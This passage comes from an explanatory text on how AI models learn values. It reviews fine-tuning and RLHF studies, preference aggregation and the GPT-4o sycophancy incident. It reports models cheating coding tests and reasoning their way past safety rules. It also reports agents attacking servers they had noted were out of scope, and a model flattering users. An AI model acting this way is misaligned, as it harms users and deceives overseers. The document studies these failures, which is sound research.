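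The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. They trained a second copy on text about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. After some general training as assistants, all three copies trained on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew. As in the cheese experiment, the examples fitted two motives and the documents supported one. In other versions, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with cases in which the two motives led to different choices and the answer matched one of them.

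The table shows how often each copy chose the charter's crew on new voyages where the motives conflicted, as a percentage.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated text | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| About profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

### The weight of 164 examples

When every example was ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model acted on. Documents about the charter raised the rate at which the model followed it from 37 to 90 per cent. When 164 examples favoured profit, these documents raised the rate only from 5 to 13 per cent, and about five times as much text raised it only to 17 per cent.

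The effect of the documents about profit withstood contrary training somewhat better. After training on 164 examples favouring the charter, the copy that had read about profit chose the charter's crew half as often as the copy that had read unrelated text. But this was the only case in which Baines and colleagues found significant resistance to so few contrary examples.

Two per cent of the examples sounds like very little, but these were the only ones that distinguished the two motives. Suppose the documents had left a learner so confident that it gave odds of a million to one in favour of the charter. Suppose also that, when the motives conflict, a dispatcher who follows the charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake 5 per cent of the time, and a profit-maximiser picks it 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each example favouring profit multiplies the odds of the profit motive by

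0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

Five such examples multiply the odds by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, which is enough to make profit the more likely motive. The 8,028 ambiguous examples are equally probable under both motives, so they don't affect the odds.

A learner that treats examples as evidence of what it is supposed to do should therefore switch to profit. Someone who holds a value does not have to reason this way. A clerk who believes in giving every crew a fair turn might ignore that principle on 164 forms because her manager insists, without concluding that she preferred profit all along. The documents seem to have given the model an expectation about its motive that the examples could revise.

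The researchers also trained some copies of the model on a set in which a tenth of the examples favoured the charter, a tenth favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the documents' influence disappeared, even though the conflicting examples should have cancelled out and left it intact. The models may have copied the mixture of choices in those examples.

The charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew on average. When the researchers varied the price difference, the model trained on ambiguous examples followed the charter about equally often at every price. After training on the 164 contrary examples, it followed the charter much less often as the price rose. A model can apparently keep to a value when doing so is expensive and still lose it after a little training that contradicts it.

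### Endorsing the charter in conversation

The researchers then questioned two copies that had read about the charter, one trained only on ambiguous examples and one that had also seen the 164 contrary ones. They gave both a multiple-choice test on the rules and asked how they would pick a crew and what they would do in other situations, such as choosing between a supplier who is owed an order under a fairness policy and a cheaper one. The two copies scored about equally well on the test, and their answers favoured rules over profit about equally often, although one followed the charter on 90 per cent of the conflicting voyages and the other on 13 per cent.

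A developer who only interviewed the second copy would have concluded that it still held the value. Its conduct may have differed partly because most assignments asked for a crew's name without any explanation, which gave the model little occasion to bring up the charter. But in tests on Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model that had already trained on text about the charter and its rules, an instruction to follow the charter by name had no significant effect. Only a prompt that listed the rules made the model follow them more often.

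Reinforcement learning produced a similar gap between knowledge and behavior. The researchers trained Gemma 4 26B by rewarding correct answers to ambiguous assignments, so the training did not contradict the charter. When the model answered without written reasoning, the copy that had read about the charter followed it only about 8 percentage points more often than a copy that had not, a much smaller difference than after ordinary fine-tuning. Both copies usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned first, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

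### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

One reason to explain values is that nobody can demonstrate good conduct in every situation. To test whether documents can teach what demonstrations leave out, the researchers fine-tuned models on assignments that always followed the charter but depended on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The other two rules, the weekly limit and a tie-break based on how often a crew had recently been deferred, appeared only in the documents.

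The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly whether or not they had read about the charter. Reading about it raised correct use of the two undemonstrated rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. Even these gains depended partly on worked examples, which appeared in about half of the documents. When the researchers replaced the examples for these two rules with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank in both models.

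The same thing happened in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on ambiguous assignments. Documents with worked cases raised its rate of following the charter from 22 to 65 per cent, while documents with only descriptions raised it to 37 per cent. A worked case shows exactly what a rule requires, and a model can imitate it directly.

Fine-tuning can also weaken rules that the training examples leave out. In a separate experiment, models read about an invented programming language and then trained on programs that used only four of its rules. GLM-4.5-Air's use of four other rules fell from 74.6 to 49.6 per cent after 1,024 examples, and a smaller Gemma model's fell from 47.7 to 9.2 per cent. Nothing in the examples marked those rules as wrong, but the models may have learned that the language consists only of the rules used in the examples.

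These rules are a hard test of explanation because nobody could work out from a belief in fairness that the weekly limit is three voyages rather than four, or that one tie-break comes before another. Someone who understands why honesty matters, however, can often see what it requires in a new case. The results are a good reason to teach arbitrary rules by demonstration, but they are weaker evidence that a model cannot take a value it learned through reasons and apply it to new cases.

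### Repeating the earlier experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated two of the experiments by Li and colleagues. In the cheese experiment, they tested whether documents and conversations do more together than separately. They calculated how much the documents strengthened a value when the cheese conversations followed, and subtracted how much the documents strengthened it without them. Across two values and six models, the difference was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases and marginally positive in one. In three models, the copies trained on documents about American values were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them.

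The researchers reconstructed some of the original data and ran each version only once, so a few of the failures could reflect chance or differences in method. Still, the finding that a reason determines what a model learns from ambiguous examples now looks less dependable than it did when only one model had been tested.

The second experiment used the agentic misalignment test to check whether the method withstood fine-tuning examples that went against the specification, as Li and colleagues had reported. A model wrote a contrary answer to each training question, and the researchers replaced different proportions of the good answers with contrary ones. With no contrary examples, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 6 per cent of trials if it had read the documents and 44 per cent if it had not. With 2 per cent contrary examples, the figures were 31 and 65 per cent. At 20 per cent, the model that had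 read the documents misbehaved in 67 per cent of trials, as often as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the examples were contrary.

The disagreement about robustness comes from the starting rate of misalignment. According to Baines and colleagues, the original chart starts at about 50 per cent for the model that had read the documents, although the main results in the same paper give 5 per cent. A model that starts at 50 per cent has little room to get worse. When the researchers retested the released models, the results matched the lower figure.

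In this experiment, the documents roughly halved misalignment when 2 per cent of the examples were contrary, a much better result than in the dispatch task. This may be because the inverted answers were replies to questions, whereas the test put the model in a simulated company. In the dispatch task, the contrary examples and the test had almost the same form.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its constitution

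A few contrary examples could plausibly end up in the training data by accident. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied a more severe case, in which reinforcement learning systematically rewards a model for breaking its rules. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers.

They first taught the model a constitution with five rules: never cheat on an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses, favour America and avoid helping anyone cause serious harm. The original model had no preference for those cheeses or for America, so these two rules served as markers of the teaching. The model trained first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on answers it had written with the constitution in its context, which was removed before training. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a judge model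 rated as faithful to the constitution. The taught models then almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

The researchers next rewarded the models for answering harmful requests reworded in a particular way and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. The table shows the percentage of new reworded requests that each model gave a seriously harmful answer to. In the last row, the judge of the constitution also scored the model's answers to the other training requests.

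| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 82 | 92 |
| Taught | 1 or less | 60 | 85–91 |
| Taught, constitution still rewarded on other requests | 1 or less | 16–32 | 57–73 |

The taught models learned the forbidden behaviour more slowly than the original model but ended up showing it almost as often. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution delayed this further. After 60 steps with that reward, the original model gave harmful answers to 67 per cent of the requests, considerably more than the taught models did. But by step 120 the taught models' rate was also far above its starting point.

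Khursheed and colleagues taught another model the same constitution without the rule against harm. It reached 59 per cent after 60 steps, within the range of the models that had the rule, so the rule did not cause the slower learning. Before the opposing training, it also gave harmful answers as rarely as they did. Teaching a model any constitution may make it more inclined to refuse odd requests, or the extra training may take longer to undo. In either case, a value can seem to resist training when something else causes the resistance.

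A second experiment rewarded models when their programs passed tests, even if they had cheated. The original model's rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the taught models also learned to cheat. Adding questions to each training step that rewarded answers that followed the constitution did not reduce the taught models' cheating, although some of the questions were about not gaming a measure of success. These were single questions with no programming tools, which may be why the training didn't carry over to the coding tasks.

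Some of the teaching survived in areas the new rewards did not cover. After training that rewarded cheating at programming, the taught models still gamed the grading of mostly non-programming tasks only about half as often as the original model. After training that rewarded harmful answers, the original model lied more often under pressure, while the taught models hardly changed. But every model, taught or not, took harmful actions more often in the agentic misalignment test after being rewarded for harmful answers.

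### Arguing that a rule does not apply

The taught models differed most from the original in how they reasoned. At the end of training, 92 per cent of their harmful answers followed an argument that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34 per cent for the original model, which often gave no justification. One taught model reasoned that an object was "just a small weapon", and another that a crime wasn't violent. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach.

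Part of the difference arose because the taught models' answers addressed the question more often. About 86 per cent of their harmful answers included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24 per cent of the original model's. But among the harmful answers that raised the issue, 72 per cent of the taught models' still concluded that no rule covered the request, compared with 25 per cent of the original's.

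The taught models' excuses may simply be a product of their training, whereas a person who excuses a lie as an exaggeration may do so because honesty still matters to them. The models had been trained to reason about the constitution before answering. In the later reinforcement learning, the model produced 16 attempts at each request. Suppose it considers its rules every time, refuses in 15 attempts, and in the last concludes that the weapon is too small to count. Only the last attempt gets a high reward, so training makes that line of reasoning more likely. The excuse didn't have to be convincing, because the judge saw only the answers. After many rounds, the model could still be consulting its rules but no longer obeying them.

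This would explain why reminders had a limited effect, since a model that has learned to read an exception into a rule can do so again when the rule is in its prompt. Putting the constitution back in the prompt reduced harmful answers in all 12 trained models the researchers tried, but most of the increase caused by the opposing training remained.

Models have recently acted against limits they had recognised. Khursheed and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The researchers suggest that training which rewards rule-breaking may be one cause of such incidents, but they did not study those agents.

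### Rules with and without reasons

The constitution came in three versions with the same rules. The first gave no reasons for them. In the second, the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. In the third, the other rules followed from loyalty to America. The model was to avoid causing harm, for example, because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. When asked about their preferences, models trained on the second and third versions gave the explanation from their own version.

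Regardless of version, all three models became about equally harmful, and they produced arguments for setting aside the rule against harm about equally often and in similar terms. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that explaining rules reduces policy misuse, but their models had not been rewarded for finding loopholes. An explanation may help a model interpret a rule faithfully but not be enough to preserve that interpretation when training rewards a different one.

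The reasons also failed to link the constitution's values. In the third version, the cheese preference was supposed to follow from loyalty to America. Khursheed and colleagues took models taught the second and third versions and, as a control, trained them further on harmless requests. The models still chose the listed cheeses at least 90 per cent of the time, but their choice of American options fell to between 19 and 89 per cent. After ordinary training on programming, the model taught the third version still chose the American option 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the second. Making loyalty to America the basis of the constitution may therefore have protected that loyalty a little, but the cheese preference evidently didn't depend on it.

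The versions differed in some results, but the differences didn't consistently favour giving reasons. When the judge of the constitution scored only the plain requests, the model told simply that the rules were binding gave harmful answers to 25 to 31 per cent of the reworded requests, about half the rate of the other two models. It had no such advantage in the other settings. On the impossible coding tasks, it cheated an average of 52 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the model given reasons based on America. The researchers don't treat this gap in cheating as a real difference because repeated runs varied so much. They also taught each constitution to a model only once, so their experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit from giving reasons.

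Sometimes an apparent benefit of a stated reason has little to do with its content. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. The model boxed 10 per cent of those answers after training on examples alone, and 95 per cent when each training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answers. When the researchers replaced that statement with an irrelevant remark, that the question was one of a larger set of problems, the model still boxed 63 per cent. The researchers have no explanation for this. Boxing answers is a matter of format rather than values, but the result is another reason to compare an explanation with other text before attributing a benefit to its content.

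### Later training on unrelated material

Values can also weaken when nothing in the later training contradicts them. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released. One had been trained only on conversations that followed the specification about survival and goals, and the other had first been trained on documents about the specification. The researchers trained both further on ordinary instructions, with answers generated by Qwen3-32B itself, and measured how often the models committed two kinds of serious harm in the agentic misalignment test.

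They expressed the loss as the share of the original improvement that disappeared:

loss = (rate now − rate after value training) / (rate before value training − rate after value training).

For example, if value training had reduced the harmful rate from 50 to 5 per cent and the rate later rose to 23 per cent, the loss would be 18 of the 45 percentage points of improvement, or 40 per cent. At the worst point, the version without the documents had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, and the version with them 39 per cent.

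Reading the documents therefore seems to have made good conduct more durable, though not permanent. The researchers ran the later training only once for each version, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also found that adding the ordinary instructions after value training weakened the effect of value training, but mixing them in from the start preserved that effect and most of the model's general ability. A developer can easily mix in its own fine-tuning data this way, although the experiments did not test whether the resulting model also keeps its values through later training that contradicts them.

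### Why the earlier results were more favourable

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the direction of the later training may explain the difference. In the work on Claude, the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas theirs rewarded the opposite in a quarter of the requests at each step. They also cite a partial exception, a 2026 report by Jagadeesh and colleagues that models trained by reinforcement learning towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models with the same amount of other training. Contradictory training does not always remove a value easily, and how a model first learns the value may affect how long it takes to lose it.

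The studies also gave different kinds of reasons. Loyalty to America is an indirect reason to refuse a harmful request. A model could accept it fully and still conclude that a small crime wouldn't affect the country's reputation. A reason that refers to the victim applies to small crimes too, so it leaves less room for that excuse. Neither Khursheed and colleagues nor the charter experiment tested such a reason. The charter experiment's documents presented the dispatcher's aim as applying the charter exactly, so they taught loyalty to a procedure more than concern for the crews it was meant to treat fairly.

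The quality of the teaching may matter too, as it did for the advice conversations used to train Claude. Baines and colleagues built their method from published work and say that leading developers probably have more effective ones. In the study of gpt-oss-20b, two of the three taught models took harmful actions more often than the original in the agentic misalignment test even before the opposing training began, at 9.6 and 6.5 per cent compared with 2.4 per cent. The opposing training therefore began with models that had learned their rules and preferences but hadn't become generally better behaved, unlike Claude after its training on advice.

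These differences are good reasons not to assume that a leading commercial model would lose its values as quickly. But they don't account for the result from Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained on the documents and good conversations that Li and colleagues had released. About 200 contrary answers among roughly 10,000 still increased its misalignment fivefold. A developer who relies on this method would need to search later training data for the few examples that reward the wrong conduct. After the last stage of training, the developer would also need to test the model's behavior as well as what it says about its values.

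## Learning values from comparisons and user feedback

Developers also train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. This suits values that are easier to recognise than to describe. A shop manager may struggle to define tact but can usually tell which of two replies to a complaint is more tactful. A developer can use many such choices to train a reward model that scores new replies, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Nobody has to state the value, so what the chatbot learns depends on who makes the choices and what they like.

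### Turning choices into rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari video games. An agent acts, at first roughly at random, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't compare them. The reward model learns to give clips scores that predict these choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to earn higher scores. The person then compares clips of the agent's new behaviour.

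The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]).

The probability is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chess ratings predict the results of games in a similar way.

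For each comparison, the training loss is

loss = −ln P(chosen option over rejected option).

The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the person's actual choice, and large when it was confident and wrong. Suppose 75 per cent of raters choose A. If *d* is the difference in scores and σ(*d*) the probability it implies, the average loss is

−0.75 ln σ(*d*) − 0.25 ln[1 − σ(*d*)].

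This is 0.69 when *d* is 0 and 0.80 when *d* is 3. It reaches its minimum of 0.56 when σ(*d*) is 0.75, so e^*d* = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The reward model therefore learns a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a modest preference, so the chatbot won't necessarily give answer A 75 per cent of the time. By the formula given earlier, a model that was evenly split ends up with odds of 3^β to 1 in favour of A, where β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. When β is 1, the model gives A 75 per cent of the time. When β is 5, the odds are 243 to 1, so the model almost never gives the answer that a quarter of raters preferred.

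The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons, agents performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep comparing the agent's behaviour as it changed. When they collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the aim, and nobody was comparing the agent's new behaviour. A chatbot can similarly drift towards answers that the reward model scores highly but that are unlike any people have judged.

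### From video games to chatbots

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for a first round of fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used its scores to guide the reinforcement learning.

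The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3. In tasks that required using only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

Pairs of contractors agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by the contractors they had trained on and 69.6 per cent of choices by others, so they had evidently learned more than individual quirks. But OpenAI had chosen, trained and instructed these contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, not with human values in general. The meaning of the choices also depended on the instructions, under which contractors put helpfulness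 to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Developers now combine people's choices with other sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewarding ChatGPT's models for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's model specification and liked by users. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. Anthropic replaces some human ratings with rankings based on Claude's constitution.

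### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two answers doesn't record how much the person cares. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A by one point on some scale of importance, and 30 per cent prefer B by ten points. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if the minority preferred B by one point or by a thousand. Yet the average benefit of choosing B over A is

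(0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 1) = 2.3 points.

How often raters waver provides some information about the strength of their preferences. If each person's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority would pick A only 73 per cent of the time and the minority would almost always pick B, so A's share of the votes would fall to about 51 per cent. But consistency is a poor measure of how much something matters, because people also waver when they are tired or the answers are long, and they can be perfectly consistent about trivial things such as spelling.

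*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms the students who need the money. The users' income is an example of what the paper calls hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

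They prove that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each alternative. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C, for an average of 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and 100 per cent with C, for an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B.

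B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on including C, because A would win if raters compared only A and B. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If everyone in the larger group pretended to like B least, B would win only 40 per cent of its comparisons and A would score highest.

The standard method ranks answers by their average benefit in some cases, such as when differences between raters add the same kind of random noise to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This is because groups with very different strengths of feeling can make identical choices, as in the 70 and 30 per cent example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that average benefit isn't always a safe goal, since it can give great influence to a few people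 with extreme preferences.

### Mixing two standards of judgement

Hidden context can also come from the question that raters answer. In a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. A reward model trained on the whole dataset doesn't receive the question that raters were answering in each comparison.

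Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when the two standards conflict. They took pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also built reward models that assign probabilities to a range of possible scores for each answer. A developer can then use a cautious score from near the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that would do very badly by one of the standards. The table shows results for one version of this method.

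| Reward model | Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher, per cent | Agreement with raters on helpfulness, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Range of scores, average | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Range of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The cautious score more than halved the error rate on harmful answers without reducing agreement on helpfulness. The ranges were also wider relative to the differences between answers when the data mixed both standards, so a developer could use wider ranges to detect an unrecorded conflict.

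The jailbreak test covered only reward models, so the benefit for a chatbot trained with them is less certain. The proof about average benefit also still applies when a range of scores is used. The range can show that raters disagree about the Pell Grant, but the developer still has to find out why, and how much the information matters to the people who want it.

### Separating values from mistakes

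Even unanimous raters can mislead a reward model if they share a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can use behaviour alone to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

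A rater might always pick a flattering answer over an accurate, critical one. A natural explanation is that she wants accuracy but flattery biases her judgement. She would make the same choices if she wanted flattery and was perfectly good at getting it, or if she wanted criticism and always chose what she wanted least. She might also want nothing at all and pick flattering answers out of habit. Further observation can't rule out any of these explanations, because each can be made to fit everything she would ever do.

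When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of the rater's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, and the contrived explanations need little more. For example, a few extra lines can define a reward of 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that picks the highest reward. The contrived explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

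We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Given any reward function and planner that fit the behaviour, we can flip the sign of the reward and have the planner flip it back, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, suppose a rater's reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for criticism, and the planner picks the option with the highest reward. If we change the reward for flattery to −1 and have the planner pick the lowest, the rater still chooses flattery, and the program is hardly longer.

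Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the natural explanation is much more complex than the contrived ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. Irrelevant numbers, for instance, can affect what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. If people's behaviour results from values and biases, the shortest program that reproduces it might contain them, and the natural explanation might be as simple as any. Even then, it would be only very slightly simpler than the reversed version.

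An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. They think a full list would be too long to write by hand. Asking the rater what she wanted doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because her reply is more behaviour, and to interpret it the observer must assume that people report their wants accurately.

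The Bradley-Terry formula already includes an assumption of this kind, that people choose the option they value more in over half of cases and that their errors are random. This rules out a rater who always chooses what she wants least. But it also means that if raters are consistently swayed by flattery, a reward model will treat flattery as something they value.

### How much a developer has to assume

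Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. Some later work supports this hope. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared ways of inferring rewards from the behaviour of simulated people with known biases. Treating a systematic bias as random error led to very poor inferences, but in many cases knowing the kind of bias made them much better, even if the observer was wrong about the details. For example, an observer who knew that a driver planned short-sightedly did better than one who assumed random errors, even after misjudging the form of the short-sightedness.

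Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct a tiny bias in behaviour that leads to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour, so better knowledge of how people choose reliably improves the estimate of what they want.

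In the flattery example, suppose raters choose the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time, which puts its score ahead by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If a developer estimates that flattery adds between 0.5 and 0.8 to an answer's score, subtracting any figure in that range from the flattering answer's score puts the accurate answer ahead. A rough estimate is therefore enough, but the developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as experts' judgements of accuracy, and must already have decided that flattery should not count.

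### The GPT-4o update

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a correct one. Reinforcement learning can amplify even a slight tendency of this kind. If raters choose the agreeable answer 55 per cent of the time, the reward gap is only 0.20, but training with β at 10 would make a model that initially gave each answer half the time give the agreeable one about 88 per cent of the time.

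OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using the service each week. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them, including one about "the clean burn of hunger".

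OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account a few days later describes several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

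A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above an agreeable one, while users' ratings score the agreeable answer 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. With equal weights, the agreeable answer leads by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The model now learns the opposite behaviour, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

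There are good reasons to distrust user ratings. A contractor who ranks several answers can see that one is more accurate than another. A user with a business plan usually sees only one answer, and may enjoy its praise without knowing what a candid reply would have pointed out. The user also has more at stake in being right. But users know what they meant to ask and whether the answer helped, while contractors have to guess. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

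### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran the updated model through its standard evaluations, had experts talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk and its model specification discourages the behaviour. It released the update because users responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

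The A/B test relied on users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was a weak check on a model that OpenAI had trained partly to earn good ratings. If people rate flattery highly, that bias will distort the training and also make the test look successful. The experts' unease was more informative because it did not come from user feedback.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a similar gap between what people respond to and what benefits them. Their program recommended one video a day to 150 simulated users, who were more likely to finish a video if it matched their preferences or exploited their weaknesses, for example with cliffhangers. When the program used data on both to choose the video each user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77 per cent of the videos. When it chose the video each user would most prefer, they finished only 46 per cent. But the first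 method left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value of −2.4 per video, compared with about +3 for the second. The researchers built this conflict into the simulation by giving tricks no value to the user, so the results show how large the gap can become under those assumptions but don't measure it in real products.

### Withdrawing and correcting the update

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could add an instruction within hours, but to remove the model's tendency to please people, it had to replace the weights that training had changed. Through feedback, OpenAI had unintentionally taught the model something close to a value,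 in that the model pleased people across many kinds of conversation without being asked to.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when users liked the model. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to value long-term satisfaction over immediate reactions. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better signal, since a user who loses money on a bad plan may come to resent the chatbot's praise for it. But it still depends on what users notice, and someone whose chatbot has agreed with their false belief for a year may be entirely satisfied.

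Related weaknesses were still measurable in 2026, such as siding with whoever is telling the story (*Consistency Is Not Validity*) and adopting a position falsely described as the model's own (*Beyond Sycophancy*). Neither paper measures flattery directly or traces the behaviour to a particular reward signal. A developer could test for such a link by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether users' ratings count towards the reward, then giving both the same mistaken plans to assess.

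## Writing down preferences compared with showing them by choice

A reward model pools the choices of many raters, but someone who uses an AI agent to book flights or manage savings wants the agent to follow their own preferences. They can describe these preferences in writing, or let the agent infer them from past choices. Economists call preferences "stated" when people report them and "revealed" when they are inferred from choices.

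Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Her past bookings might have shown that she avoids long layovers, but they wouldn't help with a kind of trip she has never taken. In a study of 147 adults in the United States, Ellis and Huang used choices between lotteries to test which source of information serves people better.

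### Thirteen choices and a set of instructions

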